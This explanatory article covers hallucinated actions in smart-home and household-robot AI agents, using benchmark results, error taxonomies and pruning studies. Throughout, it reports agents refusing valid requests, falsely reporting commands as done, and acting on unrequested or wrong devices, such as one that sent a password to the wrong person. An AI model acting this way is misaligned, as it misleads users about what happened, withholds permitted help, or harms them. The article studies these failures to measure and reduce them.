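# Hallucinated actions in embodied and tool-using AI agents

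## What a hallucinated action is and where errors enter

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that sends commands to other software as well as producing text. These commands can switch a lamp on or off, edit a calendar, delete a file or drive a robot. Researchers call an agent embodied when its outputs change the physical world, whether through a robot body or connected devices in a home. A hallucinated action is an agent's action, or its report of one, that does not match the user's request or the real state of the world. For example, an agent might send a command to a lamp that does not exist, or report that it turned off the kitchen light when the light is still on.

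*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to 2019 work on machine translation, where it meant translations unrelated to the source sentence. It later came to cover summaries that go beyond their source, then false statements of fact, and then actions. Researchers still disagree about how broadly it should apply. A concrete command makes the dispute easier to follow, because many of the errors start in parts of the system that don't involve a language model.

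### One command on its way to the lamp

When a person says "turn off the kitchen light" to a smart speaker, the command passes through speech recognition, a language model, a cloud service, and often a hub in the home before it reaches the lamp. A confirmation then travels back. Products arrange these steps differently, and some homes don't use the cloud.

*Assist pipelines*, part of the developer documentation for the open-source home-automation system Home Assistant, divides a voice assistant into wake-word detection, speech to text, intent recognition (working out what the user wants) and text to speech, and lists error codes for each. The codes cover speech that yields no transcript and a broken audio stream, but not a transcript that is complete and wrong. There could hardly be a code for that, since the software has nothing to compare the transcript with. If speech to text turns "off"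 into "on", every later step can work correctly on the wrong sentence. A voice on the television can also trigger the wake-word detector, and then the agent acts on a request that nobody made.

The transcript then goes to the language model, together with a description of the home. Home Assistant gives the model access only to the devices that the owner has made available to the assistant, and the model has to pick the one that "kitchen light" refers to. This step is called grounding, which means tying a command to the objects, devices and states that are really present. There are two candidates if the home has a "Kitchen Ceiling" and a "Kitchen Counter", and none if the kitchen has no light, in which case the request is infeasible and the model should say so. But language models produce likely text, so the model may instead name a "Kitchen Light" that doesn't exist, because that is a very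 likely name for a device.

The model's choice leaves it as a tool call, a structured command that names a function and its arguments. On the pattern of Home Assistant's *Firing intents*, it looks like this:

```
{
  "name": "HassTurnOff",
  "data": { "name": "Kitchen Light" }
}
```

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), separates two ways to get such a command wrong. In tool selection, the model picks a function that does not exist or does not fit. For example, a travel assistant calls an invented "get kyoto travel info" instead of the real function, "recommend tourist spots". In tool calling, the function is right but the arguments are wrong, missing or made up, as when the same assistant adds a language setting that the function does not accept. Home Assistant validates the arguments of each call against a schema, a description of the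 permitted fields and types. This check can catch a malformed argument but not the wrong name "Bedroom Light", which is as well formed as "Kitchen Light".

Ordinary software and hardware carry the command from here to the lamp. Amazon documents this process for its Alexa assistant in five steps. The customer speaks; Alexa sends a "TurnOff" directive to the add-on code for that brand of device; the code sends the device's own cloud service a request to turn off the light; the cloud service handles the request and responds to the code; the code sends a confirmation to Alexa. The command may never arrive, or it may arrive but the confirmation may get lost or come too late, so that the user hears of a problem even though the light is already off.

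A quick reply to a command doesn't always confirm that the device has carried it out. *action.devices.EXECUTE*, which specifies the messages that carry commands to devices on Google's platform, allows five statuses in a reply: SUCCESS, PENDING, OFFLINE, EXCEPTIONS and ERROR. PENDING means that the command is in a queue and should succeed. An assistant that receives PENDING and tells the user the kitchen lights are off is reporting an expected result as if it had already happened.

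Many lamps have no internet connection and take their commands by radio from a hub, or bridge. Amazon has an error type, BRIDGE_UNREACHABLE, for when the hub is off or disconnected from the home network. Such failures are comparatively harmless because they come with a message. According to Google's *Handle errors and exceptions*, when a light on Google's platform reports itself offline, the user hears that the device is not available right now.

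At the lamp, the command is meant to cause a state transition, a change of device state (the device's current settings) from on to off. A relay can stick, or a radio message can go missing on the last few metres. If the transition does not happen, or happens wrongly, and no error reaches the agent, the result is a silent failure. Lin and colleagues build this possibility into their mathematical description of an agent. Their transition function assigns probabilities to the states that may follow an action, and they illustrate it with a "turn off lights" command that reaches the desired state 90% of the time and leaves the lights unchanged 10% of the time, because of network latency or system errors. (The figures are an illustration. Nobody measured them.)

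The last step is the spoken confirmation. A reply in the format of Home Assistant's *Conversation API* has one list of devices that succeeded, another of those that failed, and a separate field for the sentence to speak. The sentence may not match the lists. In *Assist Pipeline executes without error but action does not happen*, a post on the Home Assistant forum, a user describes a log with the sentence "Okay. Dining room lights on." and nothing in either list. No light had come on. The opposite also happens. In *Incorrect Voice Response from Gemini for Thermostat “Turn on” Command*, GregGp describes a thermostat that turned on and returned SUCCESS while Google's assistant apologised for failing to turn it on. These are single users' accounts, so they are good evidence that such mismatches occur but don't show how often.

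### Five kinds of error

What the person in the kitchen meets at the end of all this falls into five kinds.

| Kind of error | In the kitchen | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Missing target | The agent sends a command to a kitchen light that the home does not have | The model invents a device; the device list is out of date |
| Wrong device or argument | The bedroom light goes off, or the kitchen light dims to 10% | A misheard word; a poor choice by the model; a mislabelled lamp |
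| Unrequested action | The light goes off though nobody spoke, or the fan goes off along with it | A false wake word; a model that reads too much into the request |
| Command without effect | The right command goes out and the light stays on | A fault in the cloud service, the hub, the radio link or the lamp |
| False report | "Kitchen light off" in a lit room, or an apology in a dark one | A late or missing reply; a wrong status from the device; the model's own wording |

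The table sorts errors by what the user sees. Research on agents mostly sorts them by where they arise inside the agent, and the two schemes match reasonably well. Lin and colleagues distinguish hallucinations in reasoning, execution, perception, memory and communication between agents. They define an execution hallucination as an agent's claim to have completed a step it did not complete, which is a false report, but the subtypes they list (the invented function, the made-up argument) produce missing targets and wrong arguments. One of their memory examples is an agent that should cancel tomorrow morning's meetings but clears the whole day, which is an unrequested action. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, labelled the errors in 140 recorded agent runs, then grouped the labels into categories that overlap with those of Lin and colleagues. Their tool-use errors are a missing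 required call, an incorrect argument, an unnecessary call, and calls that conflict because the agent issues them in parallel.

Neither taxonomy has a category for a correct command that has no effect. In the survey, this failure appears only as that 10% in the transition function. The omission makes sense for researchers who want to improve models, since training can't fix a stuck relay, but it leaves out what looks to users like one of the most common failures.

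### Preconditions, postconditions and what the model can see

Programmers describe an action by its preconditions, which must hold before it runs, and its postconditions, which must hold afterwards. The preconditions for turning off the kitchen light are that the light exists, that it accepts an off command and that the hub can reach it. The light need not already be on, because "set to off" is idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. The postconditions are that the light is off and that everything else, including the oven and the front door, is unchanged.

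*SMH-Bench* (2026), a smart-home test from the appliance maker Midea and several universities, implements both. It runs agents in a simulated home, where each action specifies a device, one of its services and the arguments for that service. The simulator rejects an action and leaves the home unchanged if the operation doesn't exist for the device or if the arguments have the wrong type or are out of range. It then compares the final state of the home with the goal and checks that unrelated devices have kept their settings.

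Both checks are necessary. A command to a missing lamp fails a precondition, so it cannot run. A mistaken command to the bedroom light passes every precondition because that light exists and works, and so does an unrequested command to the fan. Only comparing the state of the whole home before and after reveals these errors.

With such checks in place, the best model in *SMH-Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 94.0% and 95.3% of single, explicit requests in the benchmark's two settings, but on only 64.0% and 70.7% of requests to set up a rule that runs at a certain time or under a certain condition. These scores measure only the agent's part of the problem, because a valid command always takes effect in the simulator. The same model should do somewhat worse in a real home.

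A real home also has no simulator holding the true state of every device. A language model has access to the home only through its inputs: the transcript, the device list, the statuses that tools return, and perhaps a camera image. Lin and colleagues therefore describe the agent's situation as partially observable, meaning that the true state of the world is hidden. The agent works from a belief state, an internal estimate that it updates after each action and observation. If the device's cloud service returns SUCCESS for a lamp that is still on, the estimate will be wrong however good the model is. Correcting it requires another input, such as a readback, which queries the device after the command to check whether its state has changed.

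More input does not always help. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models at moments when an action had failed to change the environment as expected and the input showed this. In one case, an agent has to message two colleagues about their passwords. Its attempt to open the chat with Mark fails, the screen still shows the chat with Mike, and the agent sends Mark's password to Mike. The models acted as if the change had happened, or made a comparable error, in 20.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 56.4% (two Llama models) of cases. We can't infer much about everyday use from these percentages, because the models are well behind today's, the researchers picked moments that invite mistakes, and the model that did the grading agreed with human graders only about three times in four. But the results do show that an agent can get the outcome wrong even when its input contains the evidence,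 which is a different fault from never receiving that evidence.

### The dispute over the word

In the narrow sense, only ungrounded output from the model counts as hallucination. Zhang and colleagues define hallucinated actions as the wrong actions that result from fabricated or misperceived information in the model's context. For example, clicking a button that does not exist is a hallucination, but navigating to the wrong page may simply be incompetence. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar criterion for robot planners, classing objects and states in a plan as hallucinations if the scene does not support them.

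Liu, Gangal and colleagues also define the term narrowly, but by a different method. They ask anyone who uses it to specify a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model can see) and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. An output is a hallucination if it implies at least one claim that is false in the reference world. Their example is an agent told to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If the agent tries to click "Submit" anyway, it hallucinates. When the agent understands the page correctly, choosing a bad action is a planning error and ignoring the goal is a failure to follow instructions.

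These two narrow definitions can classify the kitchen example differently. Suppose the cloud service wrongly returns SUCCESS, the light stays on, and the model produces "Kitchen light off". Zhang and colleagues' definition does not count this as a hallucination, because the model was faithful to everything in its context. Liu, Gangal and colleagues' definition makes the answer depend on the reference world. The sentence is true if that world is the message log, but if it is the actual kitchen, the sentence is false and the model has hallucinated, even though it had no way of knowing the light was still on. The survey by Lin and colleagues has a similar weakness. It describes agent hallucination as an error that arises within the agent's own cognitive processes, but lists distorted camera lenses and drifting sensors among the causes.

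The broad use drops this distinction and covers any mismatch the user meets, including timeouts and software bugs. Its drawback is that it puts faults with different remedies under one name. Retraining might stop a model from inventing lamps, for example, but it will not recover a lost acknowledgement. Its advantage is that it doesn't require people to tell these faults apart, which the user in the kitchen cannot do and later readers of the user's complaint often cannot do either. From here on, "hallucinated action" has the broad sense, and the cause is named in each case as far as the evidence allows.

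Finding the cause of a hallucination is hard even with a complete record of the run. Liu, Yang and colleagues gave 13 language models 693 recorded agent runs, 443 of which contained a hallucination, and asked them to identify the step that caused the run to go wrong. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1% of cases. On tool-use errors, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%, compared with 7.2% for random guessing. These runs were harder than usual because the researchers had excluded every run on which four AI judges agreed. But the human annotators, who were graduate-level AI specialists with reference solutions, also initially agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time.

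## Smart-home commands for devices that do not exist

A command for a missing device is the easiest hallucinated action to test for, because the home's device list determines the correct response. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests agents this way with more than 170,000 generated instructions for 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices of at least ten types.

Their program first listed commands that a home could carry out and commands that it could not because the device or function was missing. GPT-3.5 then reworded each command as something a person might say. The missing devices are ones a home could plausibly have. For example, the code for a living room installs either an air conditioner or both a heater and a fan, and records whatever it left out as missing. A model that relies on what living rooms usually contain, without checking the list of installed devices,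 will send commands to heaters that aren't there.

The model receives the current state of every device, the functions that each device accepts, and the instruction. The prompt states explicitly that the model must return the right command, or `error_input` if the device or function does not exist. An instruction for one device is either valid or invalid, and an instruction for several devices is all valid, all invalid or mixed, which makes five types. The table shows one shortened example each of a valid, an invalid and a mixed instruction.

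| Instruction | Correct output |
|---|---|
| **Valid:** balcony light to 50% brightness | `balcony.light.set_brightness(50)` |
| **Invalid:** pause the living-room media player | `error_input` |
| **Mixed:** guest-bedroom air conditioner to 16 degrees, | `guest_bedroom.air_conditioner.set_temperature(16)` |
| study lights off, | `study_room.light.turn_off()` |
| balcony media player down by 30 percent, | `error_input` |
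| master-bedroom dehumidifier to 60, | `error_input` |
| bathroom heating to 27 degrees | `bathroom.heating.set_temperature(27)` |

Some wrong answers would do more damage in a real home than others. A command to pause the missing media player fails, and the user loses a few seconds. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution*, describe a worse case from the same benchmark. The instruction was to set the dehumidifier in the store room to 0, but that room had no dehumidifier. SAGE, an existing smart-home agent, set the one in the study to 0 instead. That command meets every precondition, and the owner has no reason to check the study.

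### Scores in 2025

Li and colleagues tested 13 models, first with the bare prompt and then with four worked examples added. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Model | One device, valid | One device, invalid | Several, all valid | Several, all invalid | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 47.11 | 0.61 | 3.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 46.74 | 79.07 | 13.88 | 0.00 | 2.09 |
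| GPT-4o, with examples | 74.25 | 87.10 | 45.71 | 61.86 | 23.35 |
| o3-mini, with examples | 83.77 | 88.36 | 57.51 | 64.04 | 38.49 |

All of these models are now well out of date, but the first two rows still show why it matters to test invalid commands. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o did equally well on valid commands for one device, but on invalid ones GPT-4o correctly returned an error about four times in five and Llama almost never did. Anyone who tested the two models only on requests that can succeed, as most earlier smart-home tests did, would have rated them the same.

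*HomeBench* reports in its abstract that GPT-4o had a 0% success rate on instructions containing several invalid commands, but this figure probably exaggerates the model's weakness. The 97 test instructions of this type contain an average of 2.3 commands each, and the scorer requires a separate `error_input` for every command, which the bare prompt doesn't mention. A model that answered each instruction with a single `error_input` would be right to refuse every command but would still have a success rate of 0%. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit, would be about 61%, compared with 55% for GPT-4o.

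GPT-4o's success rate rose from 0% to 61.86% when it was given the worked examples, which include a mixed instruction with one `error_input` for each impossible part. Li and colleagues published no breakdown of the errors in the run without examples, so this explanation is an inference. It seems more likely than the alternative, that GPT-4o could reject one impossible command 79% of the time but never two together.

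### Refusing commands that are valid

GPT-4o's first scores, 79.07% on invalid commands and 46.74% on valid ones, suggest that it refuses too readily. The paper's error analysis partly confirms this. Its counts match the run with examples, in which GPT-4o failed on 1,593 of the 6,187 valid single-device commands. In 805 of these failures, the model returned `error_input`, so it refused 13% of the valid single-device commands even with examples. In one case, the user asked for the bedroom light at 50% and the model refused, apparently because the light was off.

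Another 668 failures were formatting errors. In the paper's example, the model put quotation marks around a heating mode when the reference answer had none. A real product could fix that with a line of code, and if all 668 commands were otherwise right, GPT-4o's success rate on valid commands would rise from 74% to about 85%. GPT-4o misread the state of the home and sent a wrong command in only 120 cases.

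A side experiment by Li and colleagues shows that a good score on invalid commands can be misleading. To shorten the prompt, they gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, only the rooms that a search step selected as relevant. For about three-quarters of single-device instructions, the search returned nothing useful about the device in question. The model's scores fell on valid commands but rose on invalid ones. In the sample outputs it answers `error_input` to everything, which was reasonable because the devices were missing from its input. Its scores on invalid commands therefore improved because it had less information about the home.

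The balance between the two errors matters more in a real home than in the benchmark, where nearly 40% of test instructions are entirely invalid. People presumably ask for missing devices much less often. Suppose that 50 of a household's 1,000 requests are invalid (an invented figure, since none of these studies measured the real one). At the error rates of GPT-4o with examples, the agent would wrongly refuse about 124 valid requests and mishandle about 6 invalid ones. The household would mostly complain that the agent says existing devices are missing, although each of the 6 mishandled requests could do more harm.

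Changes to the software around the model can make an assistant too quick to act or too restrictive. Jin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B first judge whether a request was possible, then checked the room, device and function in each command against the home's records. Success on invalid single-device commands rose from 14.07% to 87.04%, but success on valid ones fell from 66.96% to 50.40%. *AdaHome* (2026), a study of small models that run inside the home, found both faults in older assistants. Harmony has a compulsory reasoning stage that infers too much from plain instructions, and it switched on devices that nobody had mentioned, with a false positive rate of 37.8%. Sasha filters out devices that it classes as irrelevant before it acts, and it often discarded the ones the user meant.

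Two newer projects improve the test's design. *Trail* (2026) builds on HomeBench with 20 new homes and replaces the single error with two, one for a device that the home lacks and one for a name that fits several devices. The distinction is useful because the assistant should say that the device doesn't exist in the first case and ask which one the user means in the second. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) uses real hardware in two working installations, with 77 requests that should lead to a command and 39 impossible ones. Some of its requests name a device that only the other installation has, so a model can't get them right from a general idea of what homes contain.

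### Why long commands fail

The two scores in *HomeBench* treat a partly correct answer very differently. Success rate counts an instruction only if every operation in it is right. F1 gives credit for each operation, by combining precision (the share of the model's operations that are correct) with recall (the share of the required operations that the model produced):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

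If a model gets four parts of the mixed instruction in the first table right but sends a command to the missing dehumidifier, precision and recall are both 4/5, so F1 is 80%, and success is zero. If the model omits that part, precision is 4/4 and recall is 4/5, so F1 rises to 89%, but success is still zero. F1 better reflects how much of the job got done, while success rate better reflects whether the user has to check. Neither reflects harm, since a lamp that wrongly stays off lowers the scores as much as an oven that wrongly comes on.

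Long instructions have low success rates even when the model is good at each operation. If a model gets each operation right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, it gets all *n* operations right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per operation, six operations all succeed about 74% of the time (0.95⁶), and ten succeed only about 60% of the time. To get all six right 95% of the time, a model must get each one right about 99.1% of the time.

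The formula can be checked against the test set's mixed instructions, which average 6.2 operations. GPT-4o with examples has an F1 of 79% on them. Using that as a rough stand-in for accuracy per operation, the formula predicts a success rate of 23%, and the measured rate is 23.35%. For o3-mini it predicts 38%, and the measured rate is 38.49%. The fit is looser for DeepSeek-R1, with a predicted rate of 21% and a measured rate of 28%. Success rates above the prediction make sense because errors tend to cluster in the same difficult instructions, and because some instructions are much shorter than average. Length alone still accounts for most of the apparent collapse on mixed instructions, and GPT-4o did about as well per operation on them as on single commands.

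Newer models have improved on part of this. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for multi-device instructions whose commands are either all valid or all invalid. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded on 75.10% of the valid instructions, compared with 57.51% for the best model of 2025. On the invalid ones it reached 83.51%, compared with a previous best of 79.17% by o1-mini. The gain on valid instructions is substantial, but the gain on invalid ones amounts to about four instructions out of 97, which could easily be chance.

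The old imbalance also remains. Qwen3.8-Max handled 84.54% of the invalid instructions correctly but only 53.88% of the valid ones, so a model's success at refusing is still a poor guide to its ability to act. Su and colleagues did not test mixed instructions, on which the 2025 models were weakest, or any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

They also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, for this task and let it look up device states and functions with tools. Its success rate on valid instructions rose from 10.91% to 75.51%, level with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it handled 84.54% of invalid ones. The training data came from the same benchmark, with the same simulated homes and style of instruction, so the model may do less well in a home with unfamiliar equipment. But when Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HomeBench in 2025, its performance held up on two kinds of device it had never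 encountered, beds and pet feeders.

### Larger homes and missing arguments

In HomeBench, a model passes if its output matches a reference answer. *SMH-Bench*, published in June 2026, instead checks the final state of the whole home, so an agent can reach the same result in different ways. It also makes harder requests possible, such as dimming every light above 80% brightness, where the agent has to work out which devices the user means.

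The benchmark has 1,100 tasks in seven categories: commands for one device, commands for several devices, ambiguous requests, automations, multi-turn conversations, requests that depend on the user's remembered preferences, and questions about the state of the home. The small homes average between five and six devices, and the medium homes average 35. The one large home has 135 devices in 31 rooms, some nested inside others.

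Each model takes the test in two settings. In the direct setting, it receives a full description of the home and answers once. In the interactive setting, it starts with a list of rooms and devices and must use tools to look up states and functions before it acts. The best averages came from the interactive setting, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.1%. In the direct setting, they scored 83.5% and 76.7%.

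In the interactive setting, automations (timed or conditional rules) were the weakest category for both Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 68.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one failure, the user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on at half brightness whenever a sensor detected someone. The agent inspected the sensors repeatedly, asked the user to confirm a detail about them, and never created the rule.

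The task generator excludes rooms that don't exist and functions that a device doesn't support, so these averages don't measure how well an agent refuses commands for missing devices. The benchmark does test a related choice, whether to act on an ambiguous request or ask what the user meant. In the direct setting, the balance between these errors varied by model. GPT-5.4 asked a needless question 60 times and acted when it should have asked 25 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often acted too soon, with 14 needless questions and 46 premature actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost evenly split, with 33 needless questions and 32 premature actions.

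Models perform worse in larger homes. In the interactive setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 90.2% in small homes to 78.6% in the large one. On commands for several devices, it fell from 95.2% to 74.0%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 80.8% to 14.0%. A larger home has more devices that resemble the right one, and a request such as "all the lights" requires more operations, each of which can go wrong.

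It also requires more lookups, and the agent may run out of steps. One user wanted a reception room to feel welcoming, with suitable lights, air conditioning and music. The agent found four lights, spent six more tool calls inspecting devices one by one, and had adjusted only one light when it exceeded its limit of ten calls. None of its commands was wrong, but it never started the music.

Another common failure is a command that lacks a required argument. In one task, the user asks the agent to start the electric water heater in a bathroom. The agent finds the right heater and looks up its `start_heating` function, which requires three arguments: a working mode, a quantity of water and a target temperature. Its call contains only the first:

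```
{
  "locator": "start_heating",
  "arguments": { "work_mode": "quick" }
}
```

The simulator rejected the call with an error and left the heater unchanged. Grounding succeeded because the agent chose the right device and function, but the command was still impossible to execute. As the case is described, the user had not mentioned a quantity or a temperature. The agent could have asked for them or reused the heater's existing settings. It could also have made up two numbers, and the call would have gone through if they were within the permitted range. That mistake would have been harder to notice than the rejected call, and with very hot water it could have been dangerous.

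Missing arguments made up 39.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's classified errors in the interactive setting and 23.4% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but only 4.5% of GPT-5.4's. In the direct setting, each of the three models made this mistake only twice. Since the tasks were the same, the models can evidently fill in such a command. The errors seem to come from working through a series of tool calls, where an agent reads a function's description at one step and has to apply it at the next. A schema check catches missing arguments easily, and the error message can include the missing field's name.

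### What breaks first in a smaller model

Large models are expensive to run, and a household device has room only for a small one. Pruning can shrink a model by removing parts of it after training. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) examined how pruning affects device commands. Most of them work at Alexa Home AI, part of Amazon. They cite deployment cost as their motive and did not run the models on home hardware, but anyone who wants an assistant to work without the cloud faces the same question.

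They pruned four models from the Qwen family. Three are dense, meaning that the whole model runs for every word, and have 4 or 9 billion parameters. They removed between 10% and 50% of these models by taking out whole layers, channels within layers, or both. The fourth is a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, divided into many sub-networks ("experts"), only a few of which run at a time. They removed between 10% and 90% of its experts. They then retrained every pruned model on 50,001 smart-home examples and tested it on more than 19,500 instructions from HomeBench, Amazon's own data, and a public set of Home Assistant requests.

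To find out which parts of a command fail first, the researchers split each command into four components. In "dim the bedroom light to 50", the operation is "set", the device is the bedroom light, the argument is brightness and the value is 50. At 10% pruning, seven of the eight combinations of dense model and pruning method lost less than 0.6% in accuracy. At higher levels, accuracy fell steeply, especially for the components that depend on the particular home. At 50% pruning, accuracy dropped by an average of 24.2% for the device, 21.1% for the operation, 20.7% for the value and 14.5% for the argument.

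Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of options. A smart home has a small, fixed set of operations and arguments that recur throughout the training data, whereas the model must get the right device and value from each prompt. The gap between device and operation is only about three points, so the order of failure is a tendency. It is still bad for users, because a model that can dim a light but no longer reliably picks the right one will produce well-formed commands for the wrong room.

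Heavy pruning also made one model refuse most valid requests. Before pruning, the older of the two 4-billion-parameter models refused 7.7% of the valid requests in HomeBench. At 50% pruning, it refused 56.2% with one method and 80.8% with another. The version pruned with the second method also took no action on 99.9% of infeasible requests, so it would have scored close to perfect on a test made up only of invalid commands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weakened model resorts to refusing because a refusal is easier to produce than a command with the right room, device and value. This is much the same effect as in the HomeBench side experiment, where the model refused because its input no longer contained the device.

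Accuracy fell most on mixed instructions, by about 10.3% for every further 10% of pruning, compared with 7.7% for simple commands. Mixed instructions require the model to act and refuse in the same answer, so a growing tendency to refuse doesn't help.

The mixture-of-experts model held up far better. Removing 70% of its experts shrank it from 35 to about 12.5 billion parameters and changed its accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.37%. However, over the whole range of pruning, its responses to 14.1% of HomeBench instructions, and to 33.7% of mixed instructions, switched between right and wrong at least once. A company could therefore replace one version with another and report the same accuracy, even though some commands its customers relied on had stopped working.

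Some of this inconsistency is present even without pruning. Zhang and colleagues ran the same full-size model three times with the level of randomness its developers recommend. It was right in some runs and wrong in others on 24.1% of valid multi-device instructions and 7.1% of infeasible instructions.

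## Household robot plans that rely on missing objects

A household robot can make the same mistake as a smart-home assistant, but over more steps. To do the laundry, it has to find the clothes, load the washing machine, add soap and press a button, and most of those steps are impossible in a home without a washing machine. Chakraborty and colleagues built the HEAL benchmark to measure how often language models plan such steps anyway. They published it in November 2025 and tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date. The main findings still hold, because tests of 2026 models found similar failures.

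### From a request to a symbolic goal

HEAL covers only the planning stage, and no robot moves. A perception module converts what the camera sees into a text list of the objects in the scene, with each object's current state and the states it can take. The language model receives this list together with a task in everyday language. It translates the task into a goal in linear temporal logic, a formal notation for conditions that a plan has to bring about. A node goal pairs an object with the state it should end up in, and an edge goal links two objects by a relation:

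```
node goal:  (washing_machine, ON)
edge goal:  (soap, INSIDE, washing_machine)
```

Other software then works out the actions and movements that lead to this goal, so an invented washing machine affects every later step.

HEAL's definition of hallucination covers unsupported states as well as absent objects. When tasked with arranging some chairs, one model set their state to "ARRANGED", although a chair in the simulator can only be clean, free, grabbed or occupied.

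To provoke such errors, they took tasks from an existing benchmark and changed either the task or the scene in one of four ways. The table shows each change applied to the same task, putting soap and clothes into the washing machine and turning it on.

| Change | What the model receives | What counts as a hallucination | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added distractor | The task also mentions a dishwasher, which the scene lacks | The goal includes the dishwasher | The original goal |
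| Removed object | The scene no longer has a washing machine | The goal includes the washing machine | No plan |
| Synonym | The scene has a "washer" and "detergent" | The goal includes a "washing machine" or "soap" | The original goal with the new names |
| Contradiction | The scene has only a table, a cupboard and a plate | The goal includes the washing machine, soap or clothes | No plan |

This produced 2,574 prompts. Of these, 1,596 use VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, and 978 use BEHAVIOR, where the tasks are mostly direct instructions to put one object in or under another. The researchers tested 12 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash both with and without its thinking mode.

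Their main measure is CHAIR, which comes from research on image captions:

CHAIR = hallucinated items / all items mentioned

If a goal mentions eight objects and three of them are absent from the scene, CHAIR is 3/8, or 37.5%. A weakness of this measure is that it depends on the length of the goal. A longer goal with the same three absent objects and 17 real ones would score only 15%, although the robot would still look for all three. The researchers therefore also report POPE, the share of the known missing objects that appear in the output. Under contradiction in VirtualHome, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's CHAIR rate was 14.4%, but its POPE rate was 40.1%.

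### Results in VirtualHome

These are CHAIR rates for objects, in percent. The two models marked "R1" learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, in a process called distillation.

| Model | No change | Distractor | Removed object | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 8B, R1 | 19.7 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 57.1 |
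| Qwen 14B | 3.6 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 13.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen 14B, R1 | 5.6 | 28.2 | 33.4 | 14.6 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |

Most models rarely invented an object when the task and the scene matched. Contradictions between the two produced the highest rate of invented objects for every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate rose from 3.7% to 38.5% for Llama 3 8B and from 0% to 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most reliable of the group.

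When the scene lacked both the washing machine and the soap, the models tended to invent the washing machine and leave out the soap, so they weren't simply copying the task into the goal. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to co-occurrence in the training data, where laundry and washing machines appear together so often that the model supplies one when it reads about the other. Another reason may be that a laundry plan can do without soap but not without a machine.

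The synonym figures count a model as hallucinating when it writes "washing machine" and the list has "washer", even though the model has understood the scene. The planning software will fail to find a match, so the error is real, but a table of synonyms would fix it. This way of counting also distorts comparisons between models. Claude's synonym rate is more than twice its contradiction rate, and GPT-4o's is almost eight times its distractor rate, so both seem more inclined to invent objects than they are.

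Some of the distractor errors are equally harmless. In one task, the robot has to put books on a shelf without bumping into a printer that doesn't exist, and a model added the goal of not touching the printer. This counts as a hallucination, but a robot in a room with no printer meets that goal automatically. The figures for removed objects and contradictions are better evidence, because in those cases the goal depends on something the robot needs and can't find.

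### Real objects in the wrong plan

A model can avoid using missing objects and still write a bad plan. One model was asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none, and it turned on the shower instead. When the task was to pick up a cat and stroke it, the model correctly noted that there was no cat, then made picking up a pair of trousers its goal. When the task was to wax the dust off a vehicle, the plan removed dust from a bed and a door. These examples came from Claude and Gemini models, the most reliable in the study.

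All three plans have a CHAIR rate of zero. A program that compared each name in the goal with the scene list would catch every absent object, but it would let the robot turn on the shower. An agent made the same kind of error when it adjusted the dehumidifier in the study because the store room had none.

To find out how common such plans are, Chakraborty and colleagues counted how many of the outputs without hallucinations were refusals or empty goals, the only correct responses to an impossible task. In the contradiction condition in VirtualHome, the share was 74% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17% for Mistral Large. So about a quarter of Gemini 2.0 Flash's outputs without hallucinations were still plans for an impossible task. When the rest of the scene suited the task and only a required object was missing, the shares of correct responses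 were much lower, at 20% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and under 6% for Claude.

A more informative score would separate these outcomes. *OntoPlan* (2026), a study of robot task planning, sorts responses to infeasible tasks into requests for clarification, plans for the wrong object or goal, plans that fail when the software tries to execute them, and cases with no plan. The shower would fall into the second group, which CHAIR can't detect. However, the study applies this scheme to only 10 infeasible tasks.

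### Asking the model to try again

Chakraborty and colleagues had three small models revise their goals after either general feedback that the answer was inconsistent with the scene or specific feedback that named the absent objects. For distractors, the specific feedback nearly solved the problem, with Llama 3 8B's POPE rate falling from 60.5% to zero. Under contradiction, its rate fell from 66.5% to 59.1% with the general feedback and to 25.4% with the specific feedback, so the model still put about a quarter of the absent objects back into the goal after being told which ones were absent.

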